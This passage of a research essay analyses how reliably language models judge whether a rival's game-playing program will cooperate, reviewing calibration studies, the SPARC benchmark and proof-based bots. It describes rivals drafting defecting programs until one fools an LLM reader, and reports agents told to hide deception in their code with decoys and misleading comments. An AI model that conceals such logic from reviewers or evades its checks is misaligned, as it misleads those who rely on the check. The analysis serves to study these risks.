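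The prompt could also do harm where most code is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models over-criticise correct code. A model told to find problems will usually report some. If most of A's rivals cooperate, lowering confidence in every "cooperates" verdict could worsen calibration and make A miss profitable games. A should test the prompt on programs whose behaviour it knows, and check whether confidence falls more for those that defect.

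Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimates made before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two improved GPT's ECE to 0.32 but left its AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher gave GPT the best AUROC in the study, 0.68, with an ECE of 0.44. AUROC should matter more than ECE for an agent with enough past cases to recalibrate, but the study used only a hundred tasks, so this ranking of the methods may not replicate.

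### Using several readers as a check

If A doesn't trust one reader, it can ask three and cooperate only if they agree. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Out of every 100 tasks, all three models were right on about 11 and wrong on about 76.

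Before any patch existed, each of the three models estimated the probability that an agent built on that same model would solve the task, so they were not reviewing the same patch. Their average estimates were 70%, 99% and 64%, so they presumably agreed mostly in predicting success. Models that tend to predict success can agree even if their estimates reflect little information about the task.

With the bug-hunting prompt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct, or about 17 correct agreements and 27 wrong ones per 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues credit the prompt, but these reviewers had also seen finished patches, so the comparison does not isolate the prompt's effect. Even 38% is low, since always predicting failure would have been right for 65 to 78% of tasks, depending on the model.

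A simple calculation shows why agreement can add so little. Suppose 30% of programs cooperate. Each reader answers "cooperates" for 90% of the programs that do and for 70% of those that defect. If the readers' mistakes are independent, then after k such answers the odds that the program cooperates are

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.7}\right)^k.$$

One reader's answer raises the probability from 30% to about 36%, and answers from three independent readers raise it to 48%. If the readers always make the same mistakes, the second and third answers add no information, so the probability stays at about 36%.

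Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which doesn't concern code, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on average 60% of the time in one dataset and 42% in another. Both figures are at least about twice the rate expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when choosing between two responses, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Using a second reader from another company may therefore help less than A would hope.

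Agreement is more useful when models write programs. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models each wrote one program per problem for 164 Python problems, and the researchers ran the programs on the same inputs. When all four programs behaved identically, 95.2% passed the tests, compared with 52.9% when their behavior differed. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, often made different mistakes, so mixing their programs exposed errors that repeated sampling from one model had missed.

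If two readers both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, their answers always match, whereas two wrong programs can differ. A will therefore probably learn more by asking each reader to predict B's moves against several histories and comparing the predictions in detail.

A model reviewing code might also favour code it wrote itself. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks with GPT and Gemini, and both were more confident in GPT's patches. GPT averaged 74% confidence in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini averaged 91% in GPT's and 72% in its own. GPT's patches had also worked more often across the full hundred tasks, so some of GPT's apparent self-preference may reflect quality. Both models were overconfident whichever model had written the code, so self-preference can't be the main cause of overconfidence.

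### Accepting and rejecting other models' code

Studies that record only verdicts can still show how much confidence a verdict deserves. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether short Java and Python functions met a written description. The same eight models had written some of the functions, and people had written the others. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the wrong ones. For Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

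Current models also accept a lot of faulty code when the faults are subtle. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests. After running stricter tests and checking the labels, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, which gave them an advantage over a model that only reads the code.

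With the effort setting on high instead of low, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong patches instead of 67%, Sonnet 49% instead of 65%, and Haiku 51% instead of 78%. These rates may overstate the problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. (Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses this kind of review.)

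Across all models and effort settings, the reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong patches and 27 of 315 correct ones, counting each review of a patch separately. They were therefore nearly five times as likely to reject a wrong patch as a correct one, but only about 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct patch as a wrong one.

The right confidence for these verdicts depends on how common wrong patches are. Shen and colleagues found that stricter tests reject about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests. At that rate, an accepted patch would be correct about 89% of the time, up from 83% before the review. A rejected patch would be wrong only about 49% of the time, because correct patches are much more common. Acceptances and rejections therefore need separate confidence levels, as with Saghatchian and colleagues' equivalence questions, and both levels would have to change with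 the mix of patches. This matters for A because the share of cooperative programs can differ a lot from one group of rivals to another.

A second reviewer can also make the result worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running them, then submitted final versions. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%. But GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8%, fixing three solutions and breaking thirteen. If the second reviewer is less accurate than the first, its disagreement shouldn't automatically overturn the first verdict.

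### Confidence in a model's own code

Barkan and colleagues studied a different judgement, a model's forecast of whether it can write a correct program itself. On 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, every model they tested overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models did better on both counts, while Llama and GPT models showed no trend. The researchers turned reasoning off so that the models couldn't solve the task before making a forecast.

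The models then received a series of nine contract offers. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. The tasks were selected so that each model could solve half of them, and each model saw the result after every contract it accepted. At the ninth contract, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its average profit stayed near zero.

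Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. The models usually accepted when their confidence was above some threshold and declined when it was below, so their poor decisions came mainly from overconfidence.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* also asked models about code they had generated, but about its security. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks that invite security flaws. Between 5 and 17% of the programs were secure, depending on the model and temperature. The ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen. (Other tables in the article give lower values for what seems to be the same measurement.)

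Some of this overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The researchers told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but then counted any program that failed those tests as insecure. A model could correctly judge that a program had no security flaw and still score zero. The programs that did pass give a fairer measure, and ECE on them was still large, at 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for Gemini and 0.29 for Qwen.

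A similar problem affects the comparison with whole software projects. The article describes calibration error as roughly three to four times as high on projects as on isolated programs, but its table gives ratios of about 1.7 for GPT-4o-mini, 3.0 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini. Many project patches failed to build, and these were also counted as insecure. Among patches that built, ECE was between 0.50 and 0.52 for all three models. That is only slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's 0.46 on isolated programs, but about twice Gemini's 0.25.

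The study also tested a prompt similar to the bug-hunting one, which asked models to list possible vulnerabilities before stating their confidence. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini's ECE was 0.55 at temperature 0, worse than without the list, and 0.09 at temperature 0.8. The study reports no AUROC, so the improvement could mean that the model recognised insecure programs or only that its average confidence fell towards the low rate of secure code.

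There seem to be no measurements from 2026 of models' confidence when they look for vulnerabilities or backdoors in someone else's code. The security figures can't be used instead, because they concern accidental flaws in a model's own code. A reviewer may recognise a familiar unsafe function but miss a harmful condition that uses only ordinary operations. For example, a strategy program can defect using an ordinary `if` statement.

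## Predicting whether a strategy program will cooperate

SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), a benchmark by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, is the closest test so far of the judgement A needs. It has language models judge whether existing programs will cooperate in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players meet for several rounds. Programs for this game go back to two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020, *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*). Researchers have since collected strategies in the Axelrod Python library, whose documentation lists 243. SPARC uses 239 strategies from this library.

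The programs have between 23 and 278 lines of code, with an average of 76. Some are short rules like Tit for Tat. Glynatsi and Knight describe others, including neural networks, lookup tables and state machines, that researchers trained to do well against the rest of the library. Their code can be easy to follow even when their behaviour depends on a long list of numbers.

### Ten rounds against a program that always cooperates

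To find the correct answers, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each strategy for ten rounds against an opponent that always plays "C", and labelled it cooperative only if it never defected. The models saw the code but couldn't run it. In one prompt, the researchers asked for an immediate "yes" or "no". In another, they asked the model to work through the strategy step by step, then requested the one-word answer in a follow-up message. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini reason without being told to, so they received only the first prompt.

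Each strategy came in three versions. The masked version has no comments and replaces class names, which often describe the strategy, with meaningless ones. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Immediate, original | Immediate, masked | Immediate, obfuscated | Step by step, original | Step by step, masked | Step by step, obfuscated |
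|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2% | 63.5% | 60.6% | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% | – | – | – |
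| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% | – | – | – |

Step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy on the original code from 65% to 83% across the ten models tested with both prompts. Weaker models gained the most. Mistral Small improved by almost 40 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3 improved by fewer than 5.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of obfuscation as minor. That is fair for o4-mini, which lost 3.4 points, but GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 with step-by-step reasoning. The results for o4-mini suggest that it mostly follows the code's logic and doesn't rely on helpful names. It may still recognise some strategies, because the library is public and renaming leaves the code's structure intact.

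(Every percentage in the published table corresponds to a whole number of programs out of 241, and many of them are impossible with 239. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion. On this count, o4-mini got 212 masked programs right and 29 wrong, and its lead over DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning was a single program.)

The correct answer also depends on the test. Glynatsi and Knight describe a strategy, DoubleCrosser, that defects in the last two rounds. It is uncooperative in a match announced as ten rounds long, but if the length is unknown, it can't identify the last two. EasyGo, another strategy in the library, defects until its opponent defects and then cooperates to the end. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it defects in all ten rounds. But if A read a correct "no" and defected in response, EasyGo would cooperate from the next round on.

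### What the accuracy figures leave out

SPARC reports no confidence data in the article or its appendix, so it gives no calibration result. If o4-mini were well calibrated on this library, its average confidence for masked code would match its accuracy, about 88%. The paper doesn't show what confidence o4-mini would state, or whether that confidence would be lower for the 29 programs it got wrong.

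The article also doesn't report how many of the strategies are cooperative, which makes accuracy hard to judge. If half of them are, giving the same answer every time scores 50%, and o4-mini makes about 75% fewer mistakes than that. If 80% of them have the same label, always giving that label scores 80%, and o4-mini makes only 40% fewer mistakes. Whatever the share, always giving the more common answer scores at least 50%. Eight of the thirty immediate-answer scores for models without built-in reasoning are below 50%, so in those cases the models would have done better by ignoring the code and always giving that answer.

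Anyone could work out the missing share, because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner have published their code and the Axelrod Python library's *Access tournament results* page explains how to get a cooperation rating for every player in a tournament.

Errors on cooperative and uncooperative strategies also need separate counts. Suppose 120 of the 241 programs cooperate and a reader makes 29 mistakes. If every mistake is accepting a program that defects, 19% of the 149 programs it accepts will defect. If every mistake is rejecting a program that cooperates, all the programs it accepts will cooperate. Accuracy is 88% in both cases, but a player relying on the reader's predictions would be much safer in the second.

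The sample is also small. At 88% accuracy on 241 programs, the standard error is about two percentage points, and the strategies are not fully independent tests. Glynatsi and Knight found after collecting their data that EasyGo and Fool Me Forever were the same strategy under two names.

### Two kinds of uncertainty about random programs

Models did worse on the 85 strategies that involve randomness. One possible reason is that predicting these strategies requires working out whether the random part of the code ever runs. For example, Generous Tit for Tat sometimes forgives a defection at random, but an opponent that always cooperates never defects, so the strategy will certainly play "C" ten times.

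If the random part does run, the reader has to combine the probabilities over ten rounds. For example, Axelrod-Python, the project behind the library, includes in its tournaments a player that cooperates at random 90% of the time. The chance that it cooperates in all ten rounds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the best answer to SPARC's question would be "no", with 65% confidence. "Yes" would be the better answer only if the player cooperated more than about 93% of the time.

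The label can also depend on chance. Average Copier, in the Axelrod Python library's *Strategy index*, makes a random first move and then cooperates with a probability equal to its opponent's rate of cooperation. Against an opponent that always cooperates, that rate is 100%, so the label depends only on the first move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe running each strategy once and don't mention repeated runs. If the first move is an even coin toss, even a reader who understood the code perfectly would get this label wrong half the time. If twenty strategies were like this, that reader would make about ten mistakes, a third as many as o4-mini made on masked code.

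A reader that says "90%" may therefore be 90% sure that B's program always cooperates, or it may be sure that the program cooperates 90% of the time. Suppose that in the first case the only alternative is that the program always defects.

| | 90% sure it always cooperates | Sure it cooperates 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "C" in round one | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of "C" in all ten rounds | 90% | 35% |
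| Chance of "C" in round two, after "C" in round one | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of "C" in round two, after "D" in round one | 0% | 90% |

The difference has no effect on A's expected payoff in a single round. It matters a lot over several rounds, because A learns everything from one move in the first case and nothing in the second.

In general, let q be the program's chance of cooperating in each round, which the reader may not know exactly. If the rounds are independent once q is fixed, the chance of ten cooperations is the average of q¹⁰ over the values the reader considers possible:

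$$\Pr(\text{ten cooperations}) = \mathbb{E}[q^{10}].$$

Both columns of the table have an average q of 0.9, but the average of q¹⁰ is 0.9 in the first and 0.35 in the second. A should therefore ask for the chance of a specific outcome, such as "C" in all ten rounds, and ask separately how sure the reader is that it has understood the code.

The probability of an answer token is a poor substitute for either number. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts about chance events, such as coin flips or die rolls, and recorded the probabilities of their answer tokens. None of the prompts involved code. Both models answered "heads" every time with a token probability of about 1.0, although the coin's probability of landing heads is 0.5. GPT-4.1 always answered "4" for a die roll, with an average token probability of 0.96, or 0.92 if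 the prompt called the die fair, although the correct probability is 0.167. Yet both models could describe the right probabilities in words, GPT-4.1 in follow-up conversations and DeepSeek in early trials where it explained its answers.

The prompts told the models to respond only with the result, and "heads" is a valid result, so a model that always answers "heads" might still put the chance at 50% if asked for it. Similarly, if B's program tosses a coin and A asks which move it will make, the reader may answer "C" with a token probability near 1. A should instead ask the reader to write out the chance of cooperation as a number.

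(The DeepSeek figures need some caution. The model answered "4" in all ten rolls, although the average token probabilities were only 0.3 and 0.59 for the two versions of the prompt. If the model had sampled its answers from those probabilities, ten identical rolls would happen less than once in a thousand attempts.)

### Calibrated on the library, wrong about the rival

Suppose someone fills the gap in SPARC and finds a perfectly calibrated reader. It predicts with 95% confidence that each of a hundred programs in the library will cooperate, and 95 of them do. If A's rivals pick their programs at random from those hundred, A can treat 95% as the probability that a rival's program will cooperate.

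But B doesn't have to pick at random. If B knows which five programs the reader gets wrong, it submits one of them. The reader judges with 95% confidence that the program will cooperate, A cooperates, and B defects. In a one-round game B earns 5 and A earns 0, and this happens every time. Nothing is wrong with the calibration measurement. It says that

$$\Pr_{P \sim D}(y = 1 \mid c = 0.95) = 0.95$$

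when the program P comes from the library's distribution D, and B has replaced D with a single program for which y is always 0.

A few such rivals can make a "cooperates" verdict much less reliable, even if most rivals are honest. The table shows how often the verdict is right when some of the accepted programs come from rivals who know the reader's weaknesses and the rest are drawn at random from the original hundred.

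| Accepted programs from informed rivals | Verdicts that are right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 95% |

Platt scaling can't separate the five programs from the other 95, and multicalibration could do so only if the five belonged to a group A had thought of in advance. The 95% starting point is also generous, given how overconfident models were when they reviewed patches.

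B also doesn't need inside knowledge. If it has a copy of the reader, it can write programs that defect and test them until one gets through. Suppose one in twenty fools the reader. After sixty drafts, B has a 95% chance of having found at least one:

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

If A's reader were much better, and only one defecting program in a thousand could fool it, B would need about 3,000 drafts for the same chance. B could still afford that, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on model calls for all their experiments, including more than 15,000 verdicts for SPARC alone. A could keep its choice of reader secret, but different models make many of the same mistakes, so a program that fools one may well fool another.

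Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call language models "approximate interpreters" of a rival's code and present their use as a relaxation of formal verification. A language model can judge programs for which nobody can find a proof, but its judgments lack the guarantee that protected FairBot, whose proofs hold for whatever program the rival submits.

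### What agents told to deceive did

In a separate experiment from SPARC, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested agents instructed to deceive. All the agents used the model Kimi K2. In each of ten stages, an agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which played ten rounds against a rival's program. Before writing, the agent could read the program its rival had used in the previous stage. The researchers ran every pairing ten times, on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and on the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes their coin.

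One type of agent was instructed only to maximise its score. A cooperative type had to do so without deceiving or harming its opponent. A deceptive type could mislead its opponent wherever this helped. It was told in its prompt that the opponent would see its code in later stages, and that it should implement any deception "without revealing it in the code."

GPT-4o classified what each program was doing. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit a weakness in the opponent's earlier program, and only they used feints (programs that seem mainly designed to mislead) with any frequency. But they did not score much better than their opponents. Every type of agent scored highest against the cooperative agents, so those agents lost something to exploitation, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the amount as moderate.

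The researchers then simulated a population in which types that earn more than average become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score replaced both the deceptive and the cooperative agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

One Coin Game agent shows that a finished program can leave out a deception that was planned for it. The agent planned to simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while making the program look like a simple rule that goes for the nearest coin. It asked for a decoy function named `naive_greedy_move` and a comment claiming a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contains neither. The instructions for writing the program banned comments, which ruled out the misleading one.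 Any competent reader could find the simulation in the code.

These results are weak evidence that deception fails. The agents had no reader to test their programs on, so they could not search for code that a reader would misjudge. The programs could not call a language model during play, though they could search and parse the rival's current code. A feint could therefore work by misleading that automatic analysis, or by misleading the opponent's model when it wrote its next program. Nobody measured whether either happened. GPT-4o counted feints using the agent's description of its strategy as well as the code, so some of them may have appeared only in the description.

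Another experiment tested programs that judge their rival's code with simple text searches. DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of such programs without coordination, and they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. The prompt suggested methods such as counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the rival's code. Both sides were trying to cooperate, so the experiment didn't test whether a rival could fool these searches, for example by repeating "COOPERATE" in an unused string.

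### An experiment that would measure calibration

Much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers could start with SPARC's programs, add new ones that no model has seen in training, and run each program many times against the same opponent. A thousand runs would estimate the chance of ten cooperations to within about three percentage points, so the labels would not depend on the outcome of a single run. The opponents should include a program like A's as well as one that always cooperates, because A needs to know how B's program will treat A.

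For each program, the reader would give a verdict or answer "unknown", and would state the chance of cooperation and its confidence in its own analysis. The researchers would also record how often its answers agreed over ten attempts. They could then compute the Brier score, skill and AUROC for each source of confidence, and report calibration separately for "cooperates" and "defects" verdicts.

Measuring false acceptances requires two rates. The first is the share of defecting programs that the reader accepts, which determines how many drafts a rival has to write to get one accepted. The second is the share of accepted programs that defect, which A needs when it compares its confidence with the payoffs. Estimating either rate takes a larger sample than SPARC's. If a reader accepts 300 programs and none of them defects, a standard calculation puts the true rate of defection among accepted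 programs below 1% with 95% confidence. With 100 accepted programs, the limit is about 3%.

In the last part of the experiment, other agents would write defecting programs designed to make the reader predict cooperation. Some agents would have no access to the reader, some could test ten drafts on it, and some could test a thousand. The main result would be how often the best draft fools the reader at each level of access, and how confident the reader is when it is fooled. Testing the same programs on a second reader that the agents never saw would show how much A gains by keeping its own reader secret.

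## When doubt about a program should mean refusing to cooperate

Even if A trusts the confidence its reader reports about B's program, A needs a rule for turning that confidence into a move. The rule depends on the payoffs and on how B's program responds to A's program.

### How likely B's cooperation has to be

Let p be the probability that B's program cooperates if A's program cooperates, and let q be the probability that it cooperates if A's program defects. B's program can't see A's move in advance, but it can read A's code and predict the move, so p and q can differ. On average, A earns pR + (1 − p)S by cooperating and qT + (1 − q)P by defecting. Cooperating is better when

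$$p > \frac{P-S+q(T-P)}{R-S}.$$

The table gives this threshold for the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and for a harsher game in which A loses 10 points by cooperating with a defector.

| q | Threshold for p, S = 0 | Threshold for p, S = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | cooperation never pays | cooperation never pays |

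At q = 0.5, defecting earns 3 points on average, the same as mutual cooperation, so A has no reason to cooperate even if p = 1. This limit on q is (R − P)/(T − P) and doesn't depend on S.

If B's move doesn't depend on A's, the reader's confidence that B will cooperate is therefore not a reason for A to cooperate. Suppose B's program has a 95% chance of cooperating whatever A does. A earns 2.85 points on average by cooperating and 4.8 by defecting. If A only wants points from this one game, more confidence in B's cooperation makes defection more attractive.

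A should query the reader once about each case, as PrudentBot does with its two proof searches. Both answers need to be calibrated. If the reader underestimates q by 0.1, A's threshold will be 13 percentage points too low when S = 0 and 3 points too low when S = −10. The benchmark by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tests each strategy only against an opponent that always cooperates, so its scores don't measure how well a model estimates q.

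### What a wrong probability costs

In the harsher game with q = 0, the threshold is 0.85. If the reader states a probability of 0.9, A expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 points from cooperating and 1 from refusing, so it cooperates. If the true probability is 0.3, the expected payoff from cooperating is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.1 points, which is 7.1 less than from refusing. An error of this size is plausible, since Gemini 3 Pro gave the software patches it reviewed an average confidence of 77%, and only 22% of them worked.

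With S = 0, the same error loses only 0.1 points. In general, a wrong decision loses (R − S) × |t − p| points, where t is the threshold and p is the true probability. If the stated and true probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold, the error loses no points.

| Stated | True | Loss with S = 0 | Loss with S = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6 |
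| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last two rows show that A can also lose points through underconfidence, because it refuses games it should have played. Expected calibration error (ECE) would count a gap of 30 percentage points the same in either game, so a reader with a low ECE isn't necessarily the best for A.

A can allow for overconfidence by asking for a margin. If its reader may overstate probabilities by up to 20 points, A should ask for a stated probability of at least 0.53 when S = 0. When S = −10, it would have to ask for 1.05, which is impossible. With stakes like these and no better information about the reader's errors, A should refuse whatever the reader says. (The 94% threshold for termination verdicts leaves even less room for error.)

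### Refusing unless there is proof

B can read A's program before choosing its own, so A's rule for handling doubt also affects what B submits. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a program, usually called DupocBot, that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. It is a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. DupocBot goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it.

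As with FairBot, no opponent can exploit DupocBot if its proof system is sound. This holds for any budget k, however small.

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, a CupodBot with a proof budget of 10 characters can't fit the proof, so it cooperates and earns S. With a budget of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. A small budget therefore makes CupodBot exploitable, while it only makes DupocBot miss chances to cooperate.

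Critch and colleagues show that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate, which seems circular. The argument uses Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If this has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can verify this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both copies find the proof. The same reasoning makes two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, although CupodBot was meant to cooperate when in doubt.

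DupocBot's caution leads it to reject cooperators it can't verify. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against CupodBot at every budget, even though CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot earns 5 points there, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, but it loses points when the opponent would have cooperated only in return.

A version of PrudentBot with a proof budget may be an example. It cooperates with DupocBot only if it finds a proof that DupocBot would defect against a program that always defects. DupocBot would defect because its search for a proof of cooperation would fail, but proving that a search fails can take more characters than the search was allowed. Whether such a proof fits within PrudentBot's budget is an open mathematical question. If it doesn't, the two programs defect against each other and each earns 1, even though each one's behaviour would satisfy the other's conditions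 for cooperating.

A could adapt DupocBot's rule to a language model and defect unless the model is confident enough that the other program will cooperate. A would still reject some cooperators, and it would lack DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation. A loses R − P = 2 points when it rejects a conditional cooperator and saves P − S when it rejects a defector. That saving is 1 point in the usual game and 11 in the harsher one.

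### Paying for a check

A may have other options besides cooperating and refusing. Suppose q = 0 and A can pay for a check that always reveals whether B will cooperate in return. If p is below the threshold, A would otherwise refuse, so the check gains R − P whenever B turns out to be cooperative. If p is above the threshold, A would otherwise cooperate, so the check saves P − S whenever B turns out to be a defector. The most that A should pay, known as the value of perfect information, is therefore

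$$V = \begin{cases} p\,(R-P) & \text{if } p \text{ is below the threshold}\\ (1-p)(P-S) & \text{if } p \text{ is above it.}\end{cases}$$

| p | Value of a perfect check, S = 0 | Value of a perfect check, S = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A further check is worth the most at the threshold, about 0.67 points if S = 0 and 1.69 points if S = −10. If a formal proof or a careful sandbox test would reduce A's payoff by more than that, A should rely on the reader's verdict.

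An imperfect check is worth less than a perfect one. Suppose p = 0.9 and S = −10, and the check passes 95% of cooperators and 10% of defectors. By cooperating only after a pass, A would earn 2.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 from always cooperating. The check is therefore worth 0.9 points, while a perfect check would be worth 1.1. A check is worth nothing if it can't change A's decision, and asking the same model the same question again may be such a check.

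Overconfidence also distorts this calculation, and can lead A to skip a check that would have exposed the reader's mistake. If the reader states 0.9 when S = −10, A will give up at most 1.1 points for a perfect check. But if the true probability is 0.3, the check would raise A's average payoff from −6.1 to 1.6, a gain of 7.7. At a stated probability of 0.99, A would give up only 0.11 points for it.

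### Asking for simpler code or lowering the stakes

A could also ask B for a simpler program. Critch and colleagues argue that some of the unexploitable programs they study give other agents an incentive to be cooperative and legible. If A defects against every program it can't verify, a cooperative B gains up to R − P = 2 points by writing one that A can verify.

However, a defector gains even more by fooling A, up to T − P = 4 points, so B's willingness to rewrite its program is no evidence that it will cooperate. The request helps only if simple code is harder to disguise. That seems likely, since models make more mistakes on complex programs, but nobody has tested it with rivals trying to deceive the reader.

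In some games, a cooperative rival may lose very little by writing simpler code. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated experiments, agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma wrote simpler programs as the stages went on, and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. In the Coin Game, their programs mostly became more complex, so a request for simpler code could force B to submit a worse strategy.

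Dividing every payoff by ten would reduce A's loss when it was wrong, but it would not change the threshold, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor. A would still need a probability of 0.85 in the harsher game. To lower the threshold, A has to reduce its loss from being exploited relative to the other payoffs. For example, if B posts a bond that raises S from −10 to 0, the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.33.

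A and B could also split the game into ten rounds, each worth a tenth as much. Suppose A plays Tit for Tat. Against a steady cooperator, it earns 3 points in total. Against a program that always defects, it loses 1 point in the first round and then earns 0.1 in each of the other nine, for a total of −0.1. If these are the only two possibilities and the cooperator would have answered defection with defection, A should cooperate when

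$$3p - 0.1(1-p) > 1,$$

which means when p is above about 0.35. A program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth would leave A with 1.7 points, still more than the 1 it gets from refusing throughout.

In repeated play, A can also use what its rival has already done as evidence, which doesn't depend on a reader. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the programs analysed their rivals' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the agents adapted to their rivals' earlier behaviour.

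### Cooperation between two noisy readers

So far, B's program has been fixed. Now suppose A and B both submit programs that cooperate if and only if their own reader accepts the rival. Each reader accepts a conditional cooperator with probability a and a program that always defects with probability f, and the two readers' mistakes are independent. When both agents use these programs, each earns on average

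$$a^2R + a(1-a)(S+T) + (1-a)^2P.$$

An agent that switches to open defection earns fT + (1 − f)P, because the other reader mistakenly accepts it with probability f. The switch doesn't pay if

$$a^2R + a(1-a)(S+T) + (1-a)^2P \;\ge\; fT+(1-f)P.$$

With the usual payoffs and a = 0.9, the left side is 2.89 and the right side is 1 + 4f, so f can be as high as 0.47. The readers can therefore wrongly accept nearly half of all open defectors without making open defection profitable. By this measure, current models are probably good enough for some games.

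In the harsher game, where S = −10, the limit on f falls to 0.25 when a = 0.9. If a is below 7/9, or about 0.78, the conditional cooperators earn less than they would from mutual defection, even if their readers never accept a defector, because they lose too many points when only one of them recognises the other.

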